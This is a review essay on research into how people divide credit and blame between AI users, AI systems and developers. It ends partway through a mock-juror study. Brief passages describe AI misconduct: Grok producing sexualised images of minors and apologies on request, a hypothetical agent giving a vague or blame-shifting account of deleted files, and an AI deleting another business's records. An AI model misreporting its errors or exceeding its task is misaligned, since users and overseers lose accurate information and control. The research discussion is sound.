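*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) compared the credit and blame people get for writing with and without AI. The 1,802 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Some read that Robin had written the post by hand, using information from the internet. Others read that Robin had typed short prompts into either a standard language model, such as ChatGPT, or a personalised one, further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post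 then turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost by using AI instead of writing the post by hand. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit: standard model | Credit: personalised model | Blame: standard model | Blame: personalised model |
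|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

In all three countries, Robin got less credit for using a standard model but not reliably less blame, as expected from the asymmetry argument. Participants in every country also gave Robin more blame than credit even when Robin had written the post by hand, so AI widened an existing gap. Earp and colleagues warn against comparing the credit and blame ratings directly because the ratings use different scales, but the changes within each scale don't depend on that comparison.

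Because the scale ended at "all of it", participants may have thought they were dividing up the credit and left some for the model or its makers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the blame scale ended the same way and participants did not leave any blame for anyone else.

Robin got 14 to 18 more points of credit for using a personalised model than a standard one in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore. In China the difference was only 5 points and could be due to chance. Earp and colleagues conclude that Robin got about as much credit with a personalised model as with no AI, though a programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. The data don't quite support their conclusion, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In the United States, the true loss of credit from using a personalised model instead of no AI could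 be as large as 15 points.

Personalisation helps test what people mean by effort, because Robin put equally little work into the post with either model. Participants who gave more credit for the personalised one must have been counting something other than work on that post. Some explained that the output drew on Robin's earlier writing and ideas. Past effort may earn credit for new work, or participants may have cared more about whose ideas were in the post than about how hard anyone had worked.

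The type of model made little difference to blame. The main exception was in the United Kingdom, where participants blamed Robin more for using either model than for writing by hand. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may trace a personalised model's falsehoods to faults in the user's own past writing, but this wouldn't explain the extra blame for using a standard model. Participants may have thought that skimming was more careless when Robin hadn't written the post, because someone who writes by hand has at least thought about every sentence.

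The exception in China is weaker. Participants there blamed Robin about 5 points more for using a personalised model than a standard one, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for experience with AI and attitudes to technology. It would be rash to attribute either exception to national culture, because Earp and colleagues recruited participants through different platforms and excluded about 30% of the British sample but only 10% of the Chinese one, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

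Robin was careless in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show whether people would give full credit to a user who spent a day checking and rewriting the model's draft, or whether they would excuse that user if a mistake still got through.

### Judging oneself

Robin was a stranger to the participants, whereas people judging their own use of AI have a reason to be more lenient. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2024) concluded from three experiments with 1,259 participants that people shift responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's.

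The second experiment provides the best evidence. Its 587 participants imagined that they, or someone called Riley, had to split $10 with a stranger and had consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. Delphi called it either ethical or unethical to keep $8 and give away $2. It had really produced both verdicts, in response to slightly different wordings of the same question. Participants then rated the person's choice from −50 to 50, where lower numbers meant more blame. The table shows the ratings when the person kept $8.

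| Person who kept $8 | Delphi called it ethical | Delphi called it unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| Riley | −20.8 | −12.9 |

Participants were about 9 points more lenient with themselves than with Riley when the AI had approved of the selfish choice, and about 5 points harsher when it had disapproved. This fits the idea that people use an AI's approval to excuse themselves. But the approval also made Riley look about 8 points worse, and Dong and Bocian do not explain why. Perhaps people think that someone else who consults an AI is looking for an excuse.

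None of the three experiments measured how much people blamed the AI itself. In the first, 391 people imagined that they or someone called Alex had put a Tesla in "Assertive" mode before it hit a pedestrian, and in "Chill" mode before it stopped safely. They then rated the car's agency, which Dong and Bocian treated as a stand-in for its responsibility. People who imagined themselves as the owner gave the car 3.9 out of 7, and those who read about Alex gave it 3.5. The difference suggests that people may see more mind in a machine when it suits them, but they rated the car only after reading about both the crash and the safe stop, so a wish to escape blame may not be the reason.

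The leniency in this first experiment was also slight, with participants rating themselves at −32.6 for the crash and Alex at −36.0. The published analysis appears to treat 1,564 ratings from 391 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. With fewer than 200 people in each group, a gap of 3 points could well be due to chance. The second experiment has the same problem, but its gap of 9 points is large enough that it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

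In the third experiment, participants judged a man or a woman who kept $8. They were more lenient with their own gender when Delphi had approved (−0.5 compared with −7.6), but not when the person had decided without an AI (−9.9 compared with −8.6). The groups had only about 70 people each, so this is weak evidence.

The excuse may have little to do with AI. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, note that people often hand selfish decisions to other people to reduce their moral responsibility. Dong and Bocian did not test a human adviser in place of Delphi, so a friend's approval might have been just as good an excuse.

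These findings are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants took more responsibility for a mistake when they worked beside an AI than beside a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues varied the partner, whereas Dong and Bocian varied whose conduct participants judged. Both patterns appear in Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, where participants took more responsibility beside an AI but still gave themselves less than they gave somebody else. In that study, they were about as lenient with themselves beside a human colleague.

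### Whose name goes on the work?

Users also have to decide how much credit to claim. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people in July 2022 to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a website with an author's name. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. The language model GPT-3 wrote the others, which participants could edit slightly, choose from three options or only accept, depending on the type of postcard. Participants tended to say that the postcards GPT-3 wrote belonged to the AI, yet no more than 7 of the 30 named it as an author for any type of postcard.

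Part of the explanation may be that the form had an empty box for the author. In a second study, 96 people chose from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them named the AI. Other details also changed, so the menu may not account for the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that some people in the first study left the AI out because it hadn't occurred to them that a program could be listed. When the same 96 people believed that a human ghostwriter had written their postcard, 79 acknowledged a human writer. Several of those who thought it unnecessary to mention the AI compared it to a tool such as Word.

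Draxler and colleagues told everyone in their study that the model was personalised, though this was true for only half the group. They found that personalisation made no difference to people's sense of ownership. Since both halves had been told the same thing, the result doesn't show whether believing that a model has learned from one's own writing makes a difference, and it need not contradict the experiment about Robin.

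People also give an AI less credit than they give a colleague for the same contribution. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a multinational technology company to imagine writing something at work with an AI or a colleague. Participants rated authorship on a scale scored from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is the sole author).

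| Partner's contribution | Colleague | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 |
| Writes half the text | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Combines the participant's notes into a text | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Writes the whole text when asked | 2.47 | 1.85 |
| Writes the whole text without being asked | 2.04 | 2.48 |

The employees considered a colleague who wrote half the text an equal author, but an AI that wrote half a secondary one. The scale works like a share measure, so the user gets the credit that the AI loses. This is consistent with the finding that Robin lost credit by using AI, because Robin's rating fell relative to working alone, whereas the employees were comparing an AI with a human co-author. Using an AI may reduce a person's credit, but by less than working with a colleague would.

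The AI got more authorship when it wrote the whole text unasked than when it wrote it on request. Carro and Lagnado similarly found that blame rose when an AI chose the crime itself. Taking the initiative may therefore increase an AI's credit as well as its blame, though being listed as an author is a narrower kind of recognition than praise.

Even users who want to divide the credit honestly may not remember who did what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, participants tried to recall which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot.

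People had the most trouble remembering the source of an idea when the work was mixed. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower when people had found the idea with the chatbot and written the sentence themselves, and 86% lower when they had come up with the idea themselves and written the sentence with the chatbot. Accuracy falls by less than the odds do. For example, if people were right 95% of the time about work they had done alone (odds of 19 to 1), a 95% reduction in the odds would leave them right about 49% of the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. A user may therefore claim a chatbot's idea in good faith or credit the chatbot with one of their own.

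### The cost of being known to use AI

Users also have a reason to keep quiet about what they do remember. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work correctly expect others to think less of their competence and motivation. According to their poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

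People who use AI can be judged less competent even when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers the same computer code with different accounts of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

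The type of task matters too. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, who found that people criticised others much less for using AI for practical jobs, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social tasks. Everett explains that using AI for a social task can make a person seem to care less about what the task represents.

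Together with the results about Robin, this gives users a strong incentive to hide their use of AI. Disclosing it reduces their credit for good work but not their blame for bad work, and in the United Kingdom it might even increase the blame. Someone who cared only about their reputation would mention the AI only if others were likely to find out or would admire the honesty. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists both considerations among the factors that could affect writers' choices, and cites earlier research in which writers who expected readers to judge them hid their use of AI.

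In interviews reported in Ye's *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), journalists at Chinese newsrooms said they used AI widely for drafting, summarising and translation but were often reluctant to discuss it, because colleagues might see AI use as laziness or a sign of weak editorial standards. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide their own methods and see only the finished work of others. The newsroom then can't agree on which uses are acceptable, because people don't discuss them openly.

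The incentive may weaken as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once AI tools are standard practice, colleagues learn less about someone from knowing that they use AI. The hiring result fits this, since people who didn't use AI were the ones who avoided candidates who did. But wider use wouldn't necessarily restore the credit for a particular piece of work. Readers could think it normal that Robin used a model and still doubt that Robin deserves much praise for the post.

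### Effort or perceived mind?

These judgements seem to depend more on the user's effort than on how much mind people see in the AI. Participants called Robin's contribution small because it involved little thought, skill or creativity, and observers described AI users as lazy. Participants blamed Robin for not checking the harmful post. One American participant wrote, "It doesn't matter how it was created." People can give all of these reasons without any view about whether the model can think or feel.

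The comparison with human help is further evidence that perceived mind does not cause the penalty. A colleague has more of a mind than a language model, so if people lost standing because a thinking helper had done the work, help from a colleague should damage their standing more. Yet the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that people judged AI users more harshly than those who sought help from a colleague. Effort alone may not explain this either, unless people assume that an AI does more of the work. Another possible explanation is that asking a colleague shows good judgement or a willingness to cooperate.

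Perceived mind is more likely to explain how people divide credit between the user and the AI. In a study by He and colleagues, participants gave a colleague more authorship credit than an AI for the same writing, and some justified this by calling AI a tool. Participants also mentioned the effort people put into writing but never an AI's effort, so they may instead have discounted the AI's work because they saw no effort in it. Epstein and colleagues found that a human artist got less credit when the AI was also described as an artist, but that description also changed what the AI was said to have done.

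If onlookers care mainly about effort, people who use AI can keep more of the credit for their work by showing what they checked, rejected and rewrote. If onlookers care more about how much of a mind the AI seems to have, a company that advertises its model as a creative partner may be reducing the credit its customers get, however hard they work.

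## Can wording or an AI's own manner shift the blame?

A newspaper can report that an AI deleted a company's database, or that the company lost its database while using an AI. The AI may report the deletion in a few flat words or write a remorseful confession. Either the newspaper's wording or the AI's manner could affect who gets the blame, but evidence about the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other. Journalists, advertisers and researchers choose how to describe an AI, while its developer has the most influence over how it talks to users.

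### The AI as the subject of the sentence

Joo made an AI seem humanlike by giving it a name and hobbies, which few news reports would do. Ordinary wording can suggest a mind more subtly. Freire and colleagues point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to think of ChatGPT as an intentional speaker.

Small changes in grammar can affect how much people blame a human. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a Mrs Smith, who sets fire to a tablecloth while reaching for a napkin. Readers blamed her more, and held her liable for more of the cost, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Other researchers later replicated the result.

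Petersen and Almor tried something similar with an AI. In their story, a language model called Dr. A.I. gives health advice that puts many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the subject of active verbs, and the other presented it as a tool. The difference is like that between "Scan AI saved many lives" and "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI". The 122 participants, mostly first- and second-year students at the University of South Carolina, rated each party's responsibility on a separate scale from 1 to 100. They gave the company an average of 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43.

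The wording made no difference to these averages. But the averages summarize the AI's ratings poorly, because those ratings clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Some participants apparently thought that a program can't be responsible for anything, while others held it fully responsible. Petersen and Almor therefore used a statistical model that relies on the order of the ratings instead of their averages. They report that participants with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible when it was the subject of the sentences (p = .032), but more experienced participants did not. They also report that participants held the company less responsible when Dr. A.I. was the subject, regardless of their experience.

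The result for the company would matter more in practice. Technology firms often write this way about their products, as in Google's announcement that "Gemini can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Petersen and Almor warn that such language could lead even experienced people to blame AI companies too little.

The evidence for that warning is thin. Petersen and Almor say that the drop in the company's responsibility was larger among more experienced participants, but their published statistics are hard to reconcile with this. The effect of wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive, which would normally mean that the effect weakened or reversed as experience grew. The "more experienced" students were also far from expert, since the average experience rating was about 20 out of 100. Petersen and Almor also did not ask how much mind participants saw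 in Dr. A.I. They measured participants' general tendency to see human traits in animals, objects and machines, but it didn't predict how responsible participants held the AI.

### Eight pages of humanlike language

A much larger experiment found little sign that wording matters. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people in the United States read seven or eight pages drawn from published articles, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. They edited each set of articles into a version with humanlike language and a plain one. For example, in a passage about people's limited understanding of language models, the humanlike version refers to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

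Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible for the harm in several short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Hou and colleagues then compared how much the rankings changed for readers of each of the two versions.

They analysed the results with Bayes factors because an ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect but can't provide evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as probable if wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of the size the researchers considered plausible. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should put the probability of no effect at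 5/6, or about 83%. A factor close to 1 favours neither hypothesis, and researchers usually treat anything below 3 as weak or inconclusive.

When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on the rankings of all three parties and on nine of the ten other outcomes, such as whether AI will replace human experts. For language models alone, the Bayes factor for the developer's ranking favoured no effect, but those for the user and the AI were inconclusive.

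The edits changed more than words like "think". In the humanlike articles, recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, whereas in the plain ones "companies use them to strongly influence" it. The plain version therefore reminded readers that companies were behind the systems, much as Petersen and Almor's instrument version presented people as the ones acting. Even so, readers of the plain version did not become more inclined to hold developers responsible.

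These results would mean little if people never changed their answers during a survey. To check whether they do, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. The table shows how their answers changed.

| Judgement | Bayes factor | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 | A change, towards a more negative view |
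| Effectiveness of safety testing | 36.87 | A change, towards less confidence |
| Replacement of human work | 7.01 | No change |
| User's responsibility | 4.83 | No change |
| Developer's responsibility | 3.27 | No change |

In this check, the alarming articles made people gloomier about AI but didn't change how they ranked users and developers for responsibility. The result for the AI's rank was inconclusive, but that rank can't have changed much, because the three ranks always add up to six. So it's possible that nothing people read in a single session would have changed these rankings, in which case the experiment was a poor test of whether wording can affect them.

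Rankings can also miss changes. Suppose someone rates the company's responsibility at 70 out of 100, the AI's at 30 and the user's at 20. If humanlike wording changed those ratings to 65, 60 and 20, the AI's rating would have doubled, but the ranking would be the same.

The two studies also reworded different material. Petersen and Almor reworded the account of the harm that participants judged, while Hou and colleagues reworded general articles and then asked about separate incidents. Wording could therefore affect how readers judge the incident it describes without changing how they judge the next one. Participants' experience with AI may also explain part of the difference in results. If wording leads only people who know little about AI to hold it more responsible, the effect would be diluted in a broader sample.

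But the earlier result may be a fluke. It comes from 122 students, depends on an interaction with a p-value of .03, and doesn't show up in the averages. Any effect of everyday wording on blame is probably small. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still matter if people encounter humanlike language for years, which a single session can't test. An experiment that reworded the report of an incident, used separate scales and recruited as many people as Hou and colleagues did would settle much of the disagreement.

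### How humanlike are the models themselves?

A user who talks to an AI for an hour gets far more evidence about what it is like than a reader gets from a verb used to describe it. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large behaved in humanlike ways. The researchers listed 14 behaviours, including expressing empathy, claiming to have feelings and claiming to have a body. Another language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each system. Three models then labelled the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two detected it.

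All four systems behaved similarly, using first-person pronouns and validating the user in more than half of their messages. They were most humanlike in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Some replies went well beyond politeness. When a simulated user mentioned feeling anxious at parties, one system wrote, "I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths."

Tests of a single reply would have missed much of this, because for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after the first turn. A system that behaved in a humanlike way in one reply was also more likely to do so in the next. The opening messages were meant to elicit such behaviour, so the figures don't measure how common it is in ordinary use. All four models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

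Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether these behaviours affect real users. They had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to be either very humanlike or much less so. Users rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, and described the first in slightly more human terms. Even the less humanlike version scored above the middle of the scale, perhaps because fluent conversation seems human regardless of the system's statements about itself.

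Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure blame, and a more humanlike manner may not increase it. In Longin and colleagues' experiment, giving a driving assistant a voice made no difference, but that assistant only gave a warning. People might judge a chatbot differently if it says it is worried about someone and then gives dangerous advice.

Making a system sound less human is also difficult. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, showed 350 people samples from 700 exchanges with language models and asked them to rewrite the replies to sound less human. In about 80% of the exchanges, at least one person saw something humanlike. Some people took even expressions of uncertainty, including the line "Confidence: 100%", as signs that the system could reflect on whether it was right. The researchers also reviewed 11 earlier papers that proposed ways to make output less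 humanlike. Only five had tested whether their proposals worked.

### What chatbot apologies do

Cheng and colleagues observe that the words "I'm sorry" convey emotion, empathy for the user and a sense of self. An apology also bears directly on blame, because a person who apologises usually accepts fault.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. For example, the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so because the wrong was theirs, commits to reform, and feels sorrow or guilt. A chatbot can easily produce words that match every item on the list, but it is unclear whether it can have the standing, the commitment or the feelings. Ashktorab and colleagues allow that its words may, strictly speaking, be only "quasi-apologies".

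In the experiment, 162 people read about a user called Alice who catches a chatbot making three mistakes. It suggests nursing or teaching as a career, seemingly because she is a girl. It also invents a reference to a research article and gives the wrong time for a reservation. For each mistake, participants saw pairs of apologies and chose the one they preferred in each pair. A rote apology just said sorry, an empathic one focused on the harm to Alice, and an explanatory one described how the mistake happened.

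Participants generally preferred explanations, but for the biased career advice they preferred empathy, and for the invented reference they had no clear preference. Every option came with the same correction, so the experiment can't show whether an apology is better than a correction alone. Participants also didn't rate how much they blamed the chatbot or the company behind it.

In the explanatory apology for the career advice, the chatbot admits to "my biased assumption" but attributes it to stereotypes and biases in its training data. A reader could take this as a confession by the chatbot or as a criticism of the developer who chose the data, so the effect on the company is hard to predict.

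Earlier experiments, which Ashktorab and colleagues summarise, measured trust and liking. People liked robots better when they apologised, and thought them more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error. Machines that accepted fault, for instance by citing a failure in one of their own modules, kept more of people's trust than machines that blamed something else. Kim and Song found that humanlike agents also regained more trust by blaming themselves, but machinelike ones regained more by blaming outside causes.

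We can't tell from these results how an apology affects blame. Based on the Path Model of Blame, it could have effects in both directions. An AI that apologises seems to understand that it broke a norm and could have acted otherwise, which makes it more suitable to blame. But among people, an apology can ease resentment, so a user might think the AI is more at fault and still be less angry.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether an AI's apology changes how much people blame its maker. An experiment could have a chatbot recommend a harmful dose of a medicine. One group of participants would see the chatbot correct the dose without comment, another would see it apologise, and a third would see the company apologise instead. Participants would then rate how much they blame the chatbot and the company on separate scales. If the chatbot's apology protects the company, people should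 blame the company less when the chatbot apologises than when it only corrects the dose.

### Grok's apology

One case suggests that a chatbot's apology could protect a company in another way. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls on the social network X. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user then asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok wrote a note that expressed deep regret for "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

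Several news organisations presented this as a real apology. The newsletter *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* quotes Newsweek's headline that Grok "Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* did mention that a user had asked for the apology, but Techdirt found that most outlets did not. The omission matters because another user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology" and received a post that dismissed the image as "just pixels", so neither post was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.

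A second set of posts was harder to interpret. The Reuters article *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) quoted Grok as saying, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The "we" sounds like a company speaking. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the statement and got the same three words. Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting, according to Techdirt.

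Smith's list helps explain what Grok's apology lacked. Grok had no standing to admit fault for xAI and no power to commit the company to reform. Several days later, Grok was still publishing images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress, at least 90 of them in under five minutes, according to a Wired review cited by Techdirt. xAI itself had apologized in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The company wrote that "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed a system update, as reported in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025).

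In January, news reports used the generated text where they would normally use a company's statement. The newsletter complains that anyone reading the headlines would think someone was taking responsibility, although no human at xAI had answered for the harm. This differs from the scapegoating that psychologists have looked for, because readers could have put all the blame on xAI and still stopped asking questions, believing that the company had admitted fault and begun to fix the problem.

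Nobody measured how readers of these headlines judged xAI, so the harm to accountability is plausible but unproven. The authorities still focused on the company. India's government gave X 72 hours to report what it had done to stop such images.

### What developers want their models to say

Developers can train a model to talk about its errors and feelings in particular ways, and some publish the guidance they use. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude about experiences Claude might have, such as curiosity about ideas or discomfort when asked to act against its values. Anthropic writes there that "these experiences matter to us", which Fortune calls an unusual position for a technology company and contrasts with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also hopes that the people who create AI models can help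 them "embody the best in humanity", which most people would take to include admitting one's mistakes.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. In a forum post, Diacoumis welcomes OpenAI's move to encourage its models to express uncertainty about whether they are conscious instead of flatly denying it. Diacoumis argues that uncertainty better reflects current knowledge, and that training a model to deny its experiences would be a serious wrong if it had any. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Grok's apology suggests one use for such rules. Asking a chatbot to apologise on its maker's behalf assumes that it can speak for the company,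 and a model could correct that assumption before writing anything.

Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, so they are not evidence of how the models actually behave. It is also unclear whether the policies on feelings would affect blame, since the emotions in Kneer and Stuart's story about a robot did not. A model that says in conversation that it feels guilty might be more convincing than a description in a story, but this is untested.

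### Should a model own its mistakes?

The best reason for a model to admit its errors is that the user needs to know about them. Someone whose files have disappeared needs to learn quickly what the agent deleted and which command it used. A model trained to avoid appearing at fault might describe the deletion so vaguely that the user looks in the wrong place, or suggest that the user's instructions were to blame. The experiments on trust also support accepting fault rather than shifting it.

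Regaining trust is not always good, however. An apology does not make the next error less likely, and a user who trusts the system again may stop checking its work when checking is most needed. A person's apology is somewhat informative because whoever gives it usually wants to avoid apologising again. People may learn little from a chatbot's remorse, as the two posts that users obtained from Grok show.

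Less evidence supports the worry about shielding the maker. Petersen and Almor's result for the company supports it only weakly, and Hou and colleagues found no sign that humanlike language changed how people ranked developers. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that people who saw more mind in a factory robot blamed the company about as much as others did. None of these researchers studied apologies, so an admission of guilt could still have an effect that humanlike descriptions lack. But the evidence so far is a poor reason to train models to be evasive about their errors.

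A developer could address much of the worry by separating the parts of an apology. "I'm sorry, we're fixing this" implies an error, a feeling and a promise. The model can often report the error accurately, but it is doubtful whether it has the feeling, and only the company can make the promise. A chatbot that has given the wrong time for a booking could write, "The time I gave was wrong. The booking is for 7 pm", and tell the user how to report the problem to the company. This would give the user the information they need without suggesting that the company had responded.

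A bare correction might seem cold to someone the system has just insulted, and participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study wanted empathy after the biased advice. A model could still acknowledge that the advice was unfair to the person without claiming guilt, because that is a statement about the harm. Journalists can apply the same distinction by reporting that a chatbot generated an apology at a user's request and that the company has not commented.

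## What does this do to human oversight and accountability?

When an AI system does harm, accountability can fail in two opposite ways. People may blame the AI for something its developer or deployer should answer for, which takes pressure off those who could fix the problem. Or they may blame whoever was closest to the system, such as its user or overseer, even if that person had little control over it. The evidence that a humanlike AI shields companies from blame is weak so far. Blaming the closest person is an older problem that also occurs with machines few people would credit with a mind.

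### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which needs those readings, disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled.

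The design of the plane made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the wings met the air at an extreme angle, the computer rejected the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had just done something wrong. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

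French investigators named several causes, including the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical CNN story did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that the rules of aviation encourage this kind of blame. Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot get less practice at flying and pay less attention, and then have to take over when flying is hardest. But US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. For certification purposes, an autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

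Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, because a software error made it report that it had delivered no dose. The operators could not have known, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the error to the computer. The story also broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a few well-known accidents how common the pattern is.

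Blame for the Flight 447 crash did eventually move to Air France and Airbus. In 2023 a French court cleared both companies, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, 17 years after the crash that killed the pilots, an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court said the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways. Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reports.

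The experiments on teams suggest why an overseer of an AI could end up in the same position. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold a human working with an AI more responsible than one working with a human colleague, partly because the human seems freer to decide. That judgement is fair if the human is free to decide. But if a bank gives an employee 20 seconds to approve each of an AI's loan decisions, outsiders see that the employee can reject a decision and may not know that the employee has no time to find a reason to reject one.

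### Blaming an AI that cannot pay

The two failures can also happen in sequence, when people first blame the AI and then shift that blame to someone close to it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Under American law an AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't find it at fault or order it to pay. A juror who thinks the AI was at fault has to assign that fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the fault moves to the AI's user or the victim instead of the deployer.

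The 199 participants were American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Before the experiment, they learned three tests for legal fault: whether the party was careless, whether the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the AI's user and the company that developed and deployed the AI.

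- Fake kidnapping: a fan clones an influencer's voice, using an AI system and other software, and shares recordings of her pretending to be a kidnap victim. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays.
- Weight-loss plan: a man gives his friend a diet written by an AI and suggests fasting as well. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
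- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI for feedback. The company trains the AI on it, strangers get the AI to reproduce long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the book.
- Data loss: a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

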